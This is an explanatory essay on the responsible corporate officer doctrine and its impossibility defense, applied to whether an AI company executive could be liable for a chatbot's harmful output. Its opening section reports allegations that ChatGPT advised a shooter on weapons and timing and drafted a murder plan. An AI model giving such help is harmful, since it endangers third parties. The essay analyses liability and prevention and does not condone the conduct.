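# What Counts as Doing Everything Feasible to Prevent Harmful AI System Behavior

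## What does it mean to say that a harm could not have been prevented?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a rule of American criminal law, a court can convict an officer (a person with authority over a company's operations, such as a president or chief executive) for a breach of certain public welfare laws that the officer neither committed nor knew about. The prosecution has to show that the company broke the law, and that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. The officer's main defense is to claim to have been powerless to prevent or correct it, which lawyers call the impossibility defense. Courts have worked out what this defense means mainly in cases about dirty warehouses and spoiled food.

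Minoru Hata was president of a company that stored food on the Hawaiian island of Maui. In 1972 federal inspectors found birds flying in and out of the warehouse, eating from bags of rice and leaving droppings on some of them. Hata's defense was that he could not have prevented this. A jury convicted him, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976). A chief executive whose company trains an AI model would have the same defense if the model gave dangerous advice to one user out of many millions, since she never saw the conversation and nobody at the company wrote the answer.

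Her case is imaginary, but such advice is plausible. Florida investigators allege that a student asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition to use in an attack, and when and where he could hurt the most people, before he killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in 2025. They say the chatbot answered, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband.

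### Three meanings of "could not"

An officer who says "I could not have prevented it" may mean that they lacked the authority, that no known technique would have worked, or that a technique that would have worked cost too much. These claims are very different but easily confused.

The meaning closest to the doctrine itself is that a person lacked the authority to prevent the harm. In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) wrote for the Supreme Court that the prosecution must show an officer's "responsibility and authority" to prevent the violation or promptly correct it. (A violation is the outcome a statute forbids, such as holding food where rodents can reach it, regardless of anyone's intent.) A night-shift supervisor who can neither hire an exterminator nor close the building has a real argument that he lacked this authority, but the head of a company usually doesn't. John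 Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and had delegated sanitation. Burger was willing to assume that no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 stores, but he wrote that this did not make the president unable to prevent or promptly fix elementary sanitary failings in 16 warehouses. The head of an AI company is in much the same position. She cannot read every conversation, but she can decide how the company builds the model and on what terms it runs.

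A lack of technique is different because it would stop anyone, however powerful. Perhaps no device keeps every bird out of a warehouse, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to train a model that never gives dangerous advice. This kind of impossibility matters most for AI, but its limits are unclear because they depend on how hard the company had to look for a technique and on what counts as one. Emptying the warehouse, for example, would always prevent harm from birds. In Hata's case, the prosecution argued that an officer who could suspend the business was not powerless, and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the point.

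A harm may also be called unpreventable when an existing technique would have prevented it but the officer thought the technique too expensive, too slow or too damaging to the product. Strictly speaking, that officer could have prevented the harm and chose not to. Burger excused only what is "objectively impossible" and did not mention expense, but other bodies of law do weigh it. "Feasible" means able to be done, but laws differ on whether cost counts and on whether stopping the activity altogether counts as an option.

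With AI, it is hard to separate whether a technique can prevent a harm from how much usefulness it would sacrifice. Suppose a filter could block every dangerous answer about medicines, but only by also blocking thousands of harmless questions from worried parents. A developer (a company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how it is used) may then say that no technique works, meaning that none works without sacrificing more usefulness than it will accept. That may well be a reasonable position, but it is a claim about which trade-offs are acceptable rather than what is technically possible.

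A developer that says it had no technique to prevent a harm also takes a risk, because an opponent can reply that nobody should run a system that nobody can make safe. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models. He argued that the company lacks the ability to properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

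### Fault and proof

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, explains that prosecutors must normally prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, usually that the defendant acted knowingly or willfully.

Negligence is a lower bar than intent because it requires only carelessness. It starts from a duty, which Open Casebook's *Duty* defines as a legal obligation "to conform to a particular standard of conduct toward another". A person who causes harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would is negligent even if the harm came as a complete surprise. However, *Forms of Robot Liability*, a study of crimes involving robots, allows a human to be blamed for a robot's malfunction only if a specific individual can be identified who was reckless or negligent in producing, coding or training the machine.

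Strict liability requires no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness, so under a strict liability food law, filthy food is enough to establish a violation. *Strict liability in the age of AI*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two egg producers, the DeCosters, who pleaded guilty and went to prison after their company shipped eggs carrying salmonella, although they had not known about the contamination.

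Under pure strict liability, "I could not have prevented it" would be no defense. The officer doctrine allows that defense, so it does not fit neatly under strict liability. Burger required "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not the impossible. Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, thought the majority was describing negligence. He agreed with that standard but objected that the trial judge had never told the jury about it. He thought a jury had to find wrongful conduct amounting at least to ordinary negligence before it could convict. The majority refused to make the prosecution prove "wrongful action" separately. But the officer's care still matters to the defense, because what a person could have prevented depends on how hard the law expects that person to try.

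Lawyers split the burden of proof in two. Merriam-Webster defines the burden of production as the responsibility to produce enough evidence to support a finding, and the burden of persuasion as the responsibility to convince the judge or jury that a fact is so. An officer who raises the impossibility defense bears the burden of production and must offer evidence of powerlessness. The prosecution then bears the burden of persuasion and must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power to prevent or correct the violation.

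The officer's half can decide a case, though it sounds light. A judge first decides whether there is enough evidence to put the question to the jury, and Hata's defense failed at that stage. The AI executive would need more than her lawyer's word that chatbots are unpredictable. She would want test results, expert witnesses, and records of the safeguards (measures meant to stop the model from causing harm) that her company tried or rejected, with the reasons. If the question reached the jury, prosecutors would have to prove that some step within her power would have stopped the output. That is harder to picture than a wire cage keeping out birds, because it takes some knowledge of how a language model produces its outputs.

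### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, a computer gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In later stages, the developer trains the model on examples and ratings of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. This training gives the model a set of tendencies, not a stored list of replies that someone could read through and approve.

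When a user types a question, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random using them, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose a model has only two possible first tokens for its reply to a dangerous question. One begins a refusal and has a score of 3, and the other begins a harmful answer and has a score of 0. The usual formula makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature setting. At T = 1, the model begins the harmful answer about once in 21 tries. If the developer lowers T to 0.5, this falls to about once in 404. With T back at 1, more training that raises the refusal's score from 3 to 6 gives the same rate.

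The developer has real control over how often a bad answer comes up, even without knowing which user will get one. Just Security notes that a model often responds differently to the same input, so nobody can count on reproducing a particular output. Removing this randomness by always picking the top-scoring token makes answers much more repeatable, but the developer still cannot foresee every question that people will type.

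### Where a developer can act

A developer can step in at six points, starting long before the conversation that goes wrong. In training, it chooses what text the model learns from and which answers to reward. In testing, its staff or outside experts try to provoke dangerous answers before the public can. It can also add filters, which are separate programs that read the question or the answer and can block it. At release, it decides whether to offer the model at all, to whom, and with what tools, such as internet access. It can then monitor how people use the model, close accounts and sometimes call the police. Finally, it can withdraw the model by switching it off or going back to an older one.

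Hogan Lovells gives companies that use AI a shorter list: reviewing the training data, testing the system and its outputs, reviewing the controls, and monitoring periodically. The list omits withholding a model from release and withdrawing it later, the two steps whose effect is certain, because a model that no one can use can't give anyone advice.

Whether a harm could have been prevented also depends on which point in time one considers. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so its chief executive may be powerless on the day of the harm even though she could have withheld approval for the release. Burger wrote that the food and drug statute imposes a duty to correct violations but "primarily" a duty to put measures in place to prevent them, which suggests considering the day she approved the release.

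### The need for a statute

The doctrine can hold an officer responsible only for a violation that a statute already defines. Hata's conviction rested on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forbids the adulteration of food held for sale. No general American statute makes a harmful AI output a violation.

Narrower laws exist. Florida, for example, raised its penalty for AI-generated child sexual abuse material in March 2026. The food and drug statute can also apply to AI indirectly. Hogan Lovells warns that if an AI system contributes to an adulterated or misbranded product, an executive's ignorance of what the system produced will probably be no defense. That warning applies to makers of food, drugs, medical devices and similar products, and has little bearing on executives of general-purpose chatbot companies.

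The gap appears to remain open in December 2026. In August, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Tech Policy Press) proposed a purpose-built offense on the ground that reporting rules "cannot mark conduct as wrongful". In October, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) was still calling for personal legal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk. Officers are not normally personally liable for their companies' violations unless they are directly involved, according to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026). The Justice Department announced an AI task force on November 5. *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*, by the law firm Sidley, lists its targets as misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people and companies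 engaged in fraud, a list that does not include developers whose models misbehave without any fraud.

As of early December 2026, no officer of an AI company was publicly known to have been charged under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Attorneys general have threatened AI companies with other charges. In December 2025, 42 of them warned of possible civil and criminal exposure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The closest test so far is Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting, which *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) calls one of the first public attempts of its kind by a state. Uthmeier has also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The criminal investigation had not produced a charge when *AG Uthmeier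 seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) covered that suit in late September, and none has surfaced since.

Florida's criminal theory is also different. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on the state's aiding and abetting law, which treats a person who helps with a crime as equally guilty of it. The office demanded charts of OpenAI's executives and senior managers and the company's policies on users who threaten violence, which a prosecutor using the officer doctrine would also want. But aiding and abetting generally requires proof that the helper intended the crime to succeed, and Just Security concludes that knowledge and indifference are usually not enough.

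Prosecutors have not found it much easier to convict manufacturers of crimes of recklessness, which require only conscious disregard of a known risk. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company. Under the officer doctrine, a prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew or intended, and the case could depend on whether the officer had the power to prevent the harm.

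## When have courts accepted that an officer was powerless?

American courts have recognized the impossibility defense for half a century, but legal writers have not identified an officer who used it successfully. Amiad Kushner wrote in 2003 that no one had. *Red Sky at Morning* (Schwee, 2021), a study of whether officers could be liable for data breaches, repeated this and gave no exception, and none has come to light since. A judge acquitted one officer in 1984, but only because he ran sales and was not in charge of the warehouse, which is a different argument from impossibility.

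The reasons the pleas failed matter more than the tally, because they show what an officer would have had to do to win.

### Before the defense had a name

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Brickey (1982), in *Criminal Liability of Corporate Officers for Strict Liability Offenses*, reconstructed from the trial record what was wrong with two of the company's products. One was "Hinkle pills," which contained strychnine sulphate, an ingredient the official formula no longer included. The other was digitalis, a heart medicine, sold at less than half the strength stated on the label. Nobody could have seen that the digitalis was weak by looking at the tablets, and finding out would probably have taken a chemical analysis.

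A jury convicted Dotterweich on three counts but could not agree about the company. An appeals court threw out his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by a 5–4 vote. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment was guilty, and he declined to list which employees that covered. He admitted that this could be hard on people who had no idea they were doing wrong, but he thought Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that only Congress, in plain words, could extend it to an officer who neither took part nor knew.

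Dotterweich never claimed to have been powerless, and the claim would have been hard to make. He could have had the digitalis tested or obtained a signed guaranty from the supplier, which the statute accepted as protection from prosecution. The government observed in its brief that he alone had the opportunity to arrange a test and had not done so. Abrams, a law professor, later read this as an accusation of negligence. Brickey thought the government meant only that a person who could have performed a duty but didn't was guilty, whether or not he had been careless. Lawyers were still arguing over this point in 2016.

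The word "powerless" came from a case against a public warehouse in Florida that stored other people's food. Prosecutors charged it with holding food where rodents, birds and insects could get at it. The trial judge dismissed the charge because he thought this part of the statute covered tampering with labels and similar acts, not mere storage. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed, as Ballotpedia's *United States v. Wiesenfeld Warehouse Co* records. One argument for the warehouse was that a warehouse operator is "by the very nature of his business powerless" to prevent contamination, however careful he is. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Wiesenfeld Warehouse Company* (1964), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, whatever the truth of this claim, it was a matter of factual proof to raise at trial. Eleven years later, Chief Justice Burger based the impossibility defense on that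 sentence.

### The two halves of *Park*

In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to John Park about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In November and December 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the company's Baltimore warehouse and found droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors big enough for a rodent, and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He spoke to his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating. When the inspectors came back in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but it still had rodents and some contaminated food.

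Park told the jury that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive than what his staff were already doing. Under cross-examination he admitted that largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the Baltimore trouble showed the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three.

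Burger's test requires the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but exempts officers from doing what is "objectively impossible". The standard narrows the exemption, because an officer who must foresee and try more has fewer grounds for claiming that prevention was impossible. Burger conceded that the standard was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but he thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

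Once an officer offers evidence that he was powerless, the prosecution must prove that he had the power to act. Burger wrote that a court must judge that power "in light of the duty imposed by the Act". The court must therefore ask what a highly vigilant person in that job could have done, which may be much more than the officer thought of.

None of this decided Park's own appeal, because his lawyers had never asked the trial judge to instruct the jury about powerlessness. The justices therefore did not have to say whether his evidence justified that instruction. They did explain that the 1970 letter undercut his defense that he had relied on dependable subordinates, because it showed he already knew he could not count on that arrangement to keep rodents out of Acme's warehouses.

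Stewart's dissent, which Justices Marshall and Powell joined, was mostly about the instructions the jury received. He called them a tautology because they amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty. The trial judge had said that he disagreed with *Dotterweich* and would therefore leave "responsible relationship" undefined. Park was fined only $250, but Stewart pointed out that a first conviction could bring a year in prison, and a second up to three.

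### A wire cage and a plowed field

The first two appeals to test the defense after *Park* came before the same three judges of the Ninth Circuit, and both officers lost.

Minoru Hata and his company knew about the birds in their Maui warehouse from at least August 1971. They tried many devices, but none worked completely. By the inspections that led to the charges, in May and June 1972, they were planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage, which the company's lawyer called "a perfect setup against these birds". Hata argued that he could not have built the cage in time because the materials had not arrived from the mainland.

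The Ninth Circuit focused more on what Hata had done since the previous August. He had not seriously considered a cage until the spring of 1972, although a cage is "scarcely a novel preventive device". The judges held that his duty to fix violations included a duty to "consider and experiment with" such a common device long before the inspections. Even with an earlier order, Hata would have had to offer proof that he could not get the materials from any source, and the only mention of a shortage was in his lawyers' brief.

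This ruling makes it hard for an officer to argue that he was powerless on the day of the violation if he could have acted months earlier. Failing to take a measure can also count against him even if the measure would have been imperfect. The judges thought it enough that a cage would "substantially, if not completely" keep the birds out. By the same reasoning, an AI executive could not safely ignore a filter merely because some dangerous answers would still get through.

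As a fallback, Hata argued that even a highly vigilant person would not have thought of the cage much sooner. The judges rejected this because cages are so ordinary. The argument would be stronger for an officer whose only remedy was new or unproven, but the judges were not deciding such a case.

*United States v. Dean Starr* (9th Cir. 1976) concerned the secretary-treasurer of a food company, who was in charge of warehouse sanitation. When a neighboring field was plowed, mice moved from it into the warehouse. Starr knew about them and took some steps. An inspector found numerous violations, and another officer reprimanded the janitor and ordered him to clean up. When the inspector returned a month later, the janitor had still not cleaned up. The trial judge convicted Starr on three counts and fined him $200 for each.

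Starr first argued that the mice were a natural phenomenon. The appeals judges replied that anyone with "only a minimum of foresight" would expect rodents to flee a freshly plowed field. He also argued that Marks had sabotaged him. Starr testified that he had left the job to Marks because "That is what I hired him for", and that he had never checked on Marks's progress. The judges held that the highest standard of vigilance includes a duty to "anticipate and counteract the shortcomings of delegees", whether an employee fails through neglect or on purpose. So Starr would have needed to show that he followed up and that Marks evaded his supervision anyway.

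### Two readings of "impossible"

In 1980 it was still unclear what an officer had to show. In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co.* (1980), Chief Judge Caffrey of the federal district court in Massachusetts admitted that the nature of the defense was "not easy to ascertain" from Burger's words. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's warehouse in January and June 1975. A magistrate, a junior judge who tries minor offenses, had convicted the company, its president Julian Leavitt and two vice-presidents.

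Caffrey set out two readings of the powerlessness defense. On the narrow reading, an officer can argue only that his position gave him no authority over the problem. On the broader reading, an officer with full authority can also avoid liability if he exercised "extraordinary care" and still could not prevent the violation.

A company president might try every known device against birds, pay for all of it, check the results every day, and still find droppings on the rice. He would be guilty on the narrow reading because he was in charge of the warehouse, but he would have a defense on the broader one.

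Caffrey chose the broader reading, although he thought parts of Burger's opinion supported the other. Burger had stressed the highest standard of care and had excused officers from doing the objectively impossible, and neither point would make much sense if the only question was who held which job. The warehouse in *Wiesenfeld* had also argued that it was powerless despite taking great care. And Burger had suggested that an officer with enough evidence could get a separate jury instruction, which implies a separate defense. Caffrey added that the severe penalties for a second conviction inclined him toward the more lenient reading. He also cited *Hata* and *Starr* as agreeing with him, but that support was weak, because in *Hata* the Ninth Circuit had expressly declined to choose between the readings.

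Under Caffrey's rule, an officer must first produce enough evidence of extraordinary care to raise the issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an officer using such care could have prevented or corrected the violation. Caffrey gave no general definition of extraordinary care but referred the magistrate to the *Hata* and *Starr* decisions, from which a reader can learn more about what falls short of that standard than about what meets it.

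Caffrey reversed the convictions of all three officers, which is the closest the defense has come to succeeding, but he did so because of errors in the magistrate's reasoning. The magistrate had convicted Leavitt just for being president, which Burger had forbidden. He had also written that keeping the warehouse clean was "not 'objectively impossible'" without making clear that he had found this beyond a reasonable doubt. The officers had not argued that the evidence against them was too weak. Caffrey sent the case back for new findings.

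### A pest program that was not enough

Barry Engel, the president of Gel Spice, a Brooklyn spice importer, could point to more preventive work than any of the earlier defendants. His company had an ongoing rodent control program. It relied on DDT until it was banned, then switched to poisoned bait, traps and glue boards on its exterminator's advice. Between 1974 and 1979 the company used four outside exterminators, who came every week or two and all promised satisfactory results.

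The FDA inspected Gel Spice's warehouse four times between July 1976 and January 1979 and found rodents or fresh signs of them each time. In the last inspection, an investigator counted more than 300 droppings on and around one lot of basil and photographed four live rodents nesting in a bag of it. In *United States v. Gel Spice Co., Inc* (1984), Judge McLaughlin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York adopted Caffrey's test and held that Engel had not produced enough evidence of extraordinary care even to raise the defense. He noted untended bait boxes, broken windows and cracks in the walls. A hole that an inspector saw in a sliding door in March 1977 was still open in July.

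McLaughlin also compared the warehouse's condition at different times. It had passed an inspection in 1972, and nothing suggested that controlling rodents had since become impossible. The company's own photographs, taken shortly before the trial, showed a far cleaner building. The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Gel Spice Co., Inc* (1985), which upheld the convictions, dates the clean inspection to July 1973, after two bad ones in 1972. McLaughlin's inference holds with either date. If a company has managed something before, or manages it once prosecutors are involved, its officers will have trouble claiming that it was impossible in between. An AI developer whose older model reliably refused a dangerous request would have the same difficulty explaining why a newer one did not.

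Engel complained that the government had never said what else he should have done. McLaughlin answered that it was up to Engel to produce evidence of extraordinary care. That burden is heavy in practice, because a prosecutor need not identify the missing precaution until the officer has shown that he took exceptional ones.

McLaughlin went further than the earlier judges by holding that only individuals can use the defense, so a company could be guilty of a violation that nobody in it could have prevented. He relied partly on *Wiesenfeld*, which is odd because the defendant in that case was a warehouse company.

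### The officer who was acquitted

Barry Engel's brother Andre was vice-president of Gel Spice, owned an equal share of the company and was present at three of the inspections. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York acquitted Andre on all seven counts against him. Company staff had repeatedly told inspectors that he was filling in for Barry and that his main job was sales. Judge McLaughlin therefore had more than a reasonable doubt that Andre had any authority over sanitation.

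Andre did not have to show extraordinary care, or any care at all. Caffrey had made the same distinction in a footnote. An officer may always answer that his position gave him no power over the problem. This disputes the prosecution's basic case, so he does not need the impossibility defense. The argument is much stronger for a head of sales than for a chief executive. Barry had also delegated daily management of the plant, but the man who ran it reported to him, and Barry chose the pest control methods and decided which exterminators to hire and fire.

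Courts look at an officer's actual control rather than job title, and sometimes at legal control the officer has stopped using. Brickey describes a 1974 case in which Shapiro, the president of a cookie company, had agreed to sell the business. The buyer took over operations on April 10, inspectors found filth on April 23 and 24, and the sale was due to close on April 27. Shapiro argued that the plant was no longer his responsibility. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that he could have done whatever was necessary because he was still president and owned all the assets.

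### Does the doctrine require negligence?

If the prosecution had to prove that the officer was careless, a separate impossibility defense would be less necessary, because an officer who had done everything reasonable would not be guilty. The Senate voted in 1948 to limit the statute's penalties to willful or grossly negligent violations, and in 1979 to adopt a negligence standard, but neither change became law.

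The three judges in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) each took a different view. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The government estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill in 2010 from eating contaminated eggs. Inspectors found manure piled to the rafters of one building, which had pushed out a door screen and let rodents in.

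Neither DeCoster claimed to have been powerless. They pleaded guilty and agreed that they had enough authority to detect, prevent and correct the sale of contaminated eggs if they had known about it. Their own record would have weakened a claim of impossibility anyway. They had eliminated salmonella at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, and the same consultants had recommended the same measures for Iowa. The DeCosters said they had adopted every measure, but the trial judge found that they had not. He sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the appeal was about whether the Constitution allowed the prison terms.

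Judge Diana Murphy upheld the sentences. She wrote that the statute does not require an officer to have known of the violation, and that the doctrine punishes him for his own failure to prevent it, not for what his subordinates did. She also concluded that the DeCosters had been negligent, but did not say that every conviction requires a finding of negligence.

Judge Gruender agreed with the result and said that the statute requires negligence. Burger had written that it punishes "neglect where the law requires care", and had not contradicted Stewart for calling this the language of negligence. Gruender also thought that imprisoning people solely for what their subordinates did would raise serious constitutional problems, and that courts should prefer a reading that avoids them.

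Judge Beam dissented. He thought no one should go to prison without some measure of a guilty mind, and that negligence was not enough. He noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. He also came close to arguing that prevention was impossible for the DeCosters, writing that salmonella problems are inherent in large egg operations given the state of the art in poultry sanitation. The Maine farms weaken that argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

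Gruender's reading probably fits Burger's language about care better, but it is harder to reconcile with Burger's refusal to make the prosecution prove "wrongful action". Under Gruender's reading, the prosecution must prove in every case that the officer was careless, whereas under Caffrey's it need not address care until the officer has produced evidence that his was extraordinary. An officer who was reasonably but not extraordinarily careful would probably be acquitted under Gruender's reading and convicted under Caffrey's.

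### Why nobody seems to have won

The defense may have value despite Kushner's finding. Juries don't give reasons, so an acquittal based on impossibility might not appear in the law reports. Many officers also plead guilty and so never test the defense. Schwee describes three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, who pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and four former executives of Synthes, a medical device company, who pleaded guilty or no contest.

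Officials also screen cases before they reach court. The Second Circuit explained that before the FDA could refer Gel Spice to the Justice Department, the local office had to offer the potential defendants a hearing, and several layers of the agency then had to approve the referral. Brickey thought that such enforcement practices made strict liability much less harsh. An officer who had done everything possible might never be charged, and the officers who do reach court are mostly those whose premises had visible problems, such as gnawed bags and holes in the door.

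The reported cases also offer limited guidance on AI, because ordinary measures were available in every one of them: a laboratory test, a cage, a repaired door, a second look at the janitor's work. No court in these cases had to deal with an officer who had used all the ordinary measures and still faced a hazard that specialists did not know how to remove. The defense seems to be meant for such an officer, but nobody knows how much effort a judge would call extraordinary in his case.

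### What an officer has to do

An officer's time to act is counted from the first warning, which may come long before the violation charged. Park had 19 months between the Philadelphia letter and the Baltimore inspection. The letter counted against him even though it was about another building, because largely the same people ran sanitation in both. By the same logic, a chief executive who learns that one AI model gives dangerous advice would have trouble claiming surprise when the next model, built by the same team in the same way, does it too. An officer needs no warning of a hazard that anyone with a little foresight would expect, as with the mice in Starr's case.

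Once warned, the officer has to keep trying measures to prevent the harm, and has to try the obvious ones early. Hata had tried several devices that failed, but this did not help him because he had not yet tried a cage.

Officers normally delegate work, and Burger did not suggest that Park should have set the traps himself. But an officer who gives an order has to find out whether anyone carried it out. Starr went a month without checking, which was too long. If an AI executive tells her safety team to fix a problem before release, she needs to see the results before she approves the release.

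Finally, the officer has to correct the problem promptly and completely. Acme had improved the Baltimore warehouse by March 1972, but rodents were still there that month, and one of Park's five convictions was for them. Full correction can keep a case out of court. The FDA considered prosecuting Gel Spice over infestations in 1972, but its chief counsel first asked for another inspection. In July 1973 the inspectors found no sign of rodents, and the agency dropped the matter until the rodents returned.

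## How much must a company give up, and must it stop altogether?

Minoru Hata could have stopped storing rice while he waited for the materials for his wire cage, as the prosecution pointed out on appeal. It argued that the impossibility defense covers only an officer who could not have prevented the violation "even by suspending the corporation's food warehousing activity if necessary". The Ninth Circuit upheld Hata's conviction without deciding whether the defense is that narrow, and the question still appears to be open.

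Nobody has to train a language model or offer it to the public. If stopping always counts as a way to prevent harm, the head of an AI company can never say she had no way to prevent it.

### Could Hata have closed the warehouse?

A decent argument supports the prosecution's reading. When Justice Stewart explained in *Wiesenfeld* why the food and drug statute can punish people who meant no harm, he quoted a line from *Dotterweich* about putting "the burden of acting at hazard upon a person otherwise innocent". A person who acts at hazard chooses to act and accepts the risk that things will go wrong. An officer who stores rice knowing that he can't keep birds off it has chosen to take a risk that the people who eat the rice did not choose.

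The prosecution's reading leaves almost nobody with a defense. A company can avoid every food violation by handling no food, and its president always has the power to order that. Even Joseph Dotterweich, who did not know that his digitalis was weak, could have avoided the violation by not selling it. The defense would remain only for officers who lack the authority to halt the work, and they hardly need it, because the prosecution already has to prove authority. Andre Engel of Gel Spice was acquitted because it failed to prove his. This reading is therefore very close to the narrow one that Chief Judge Caffrey rejected in 1980.

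Counting departure from the business as a way to prevent harm also fits badly with *Wiesenfeld*, in which the warehouse argued that the nature of its business made it powerless. If a company can always prevent harm by leaving its business, the nature of that business can never make it powerless. The U.S. Supreme Court could have rejected the argument on that ground, but Justice Stewart left the warehouse free to prove it at trial, which would have been odd if no evidence could help. This isn't conclusive, since he took no position on whether the claim was true and did not have to consider what would prove it.

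A more moderate version of the prosecution's argument is easier to accept. The prosecution spoke of suspending the warehousing, which is much less drastic than going out of business. Hata knew about the birds and knew that his other devices had failed, and he had a cage on order. He could perhaps have moved the rice elsewhere until the cage was up. A court could expect an officer in his position to do that without ruling that a business with some unavoidable hazard must never open. No court seems to have made this distinction, but it fits Chief Justice Burger's demand in *Park* that officers correct violations promptly.

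### When doing one's best was no defense

Before *Park*, some judges doubted that impossibility was a defense at all. In August 1967, inspectors found bags of lentils and split peas contaminated by mice at a food plant in Hialeah, Florida. The plant's president, R. H. Hammond Sr., said that the mice had arrived with the bags, that nobody at the plant could have discovered them, and that he was powerless to prevent the damage they did. A qualified expert supported him. The trial judge convicted him anyway and fined him $200 and his company $2,300. The Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal in *United States v. Hammond Milling Co* (1969).

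Hammond's argument is closer than Hata's to one an AI executive might make. Hata could see his birds, whereas Hammond claimed that the hazard had arrived hidden among goods from someone else. A developer might similarly say that a dangerous tendency came from something hidden in billions of pages of training text.

Three years later, in *United States v. 1,200 Cans, Pasteurized Whole Eggs, Etc* (1972), Sidney Smith, a federal judge in the Northern District of Georgia, cited *Hammond Milling* for the proposition that "impossibility technically furnishes no defense". He added that "doing the best he can" was certainly no defense for a food processor. The case concerned frozen eggs from an Alabama plant whose workers broke the shells by hand. Government scientists found salmonella in one of twenty samples from one lot, and Smith held that the government could condemn the whole lot.

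His remark sounds harsher than it was, because nobody in that case faced a fine or prison. The government wanted to destroy the eggs, and the company that had bought them wanted them back. Salmonella is equally dangerous however careful the packer was, so a court deciding whether the eggs can be sold doesn't need to consider the packer's efforts. Whether to punish the packer is a different question. A court or regulator could separate the two questions for AI as well, by ordering a dangerous model off the market without finding any officer guilty.

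*Park* was also decided after both rulings and recognized a defense for officers, so an officer today has a better answer to Smith's remark than Hammond had. A company may not have a better answer, because Judge McLaughlin held in *Gel Spice* that only individuals can use the defense.

Smith wrote that strictly enforcing the ban on filthy food would "ban virtually all processed food from interstate commerce", because a scientist with a microscope could find something filthy in almost anything people eat. The statute lets officials avoid this by setting tolerances, levels of contamination below which they don't prosecute. They had set none for egg products, and no American regulator appears to have set one for harmful answers from a language model. Without one, a strict ban on harmful outputs would make every large chatbot company a violator, and officials would have to decide case by case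 whom to pursue.

Congress can require companies to meet a standard even if they cannot. In the early 1970s, Missouri adopted a plan that limited the sulfur dioxide power plants around St. Louis could emit. Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired plants there, said it could not comply for economic and technological reasons and asked the courts to overturn federal approval of the plan. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that federal officials could not reject a state's plan because it was infeasible. Congress had set limits that might seem unattainable in order to force companies to invent better equipment, an approach known as technology forcing. The Court said a state could insist on clean air and accept that it might "lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible".

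Under Marshall's opinion, a plant that missed the limits did not necessarily have to close. The company could ask the state for an exemption or more time, and a federal compliance order had to allow a reasonable period and take good faith efforts into account. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but thought Congress would have struck a different balance if it had fully understood the "draconian possibility" of shutting down a utility over a standard that no technology could meet. Burger, who had written *Park* a year earlier, joined Powell's opinion.

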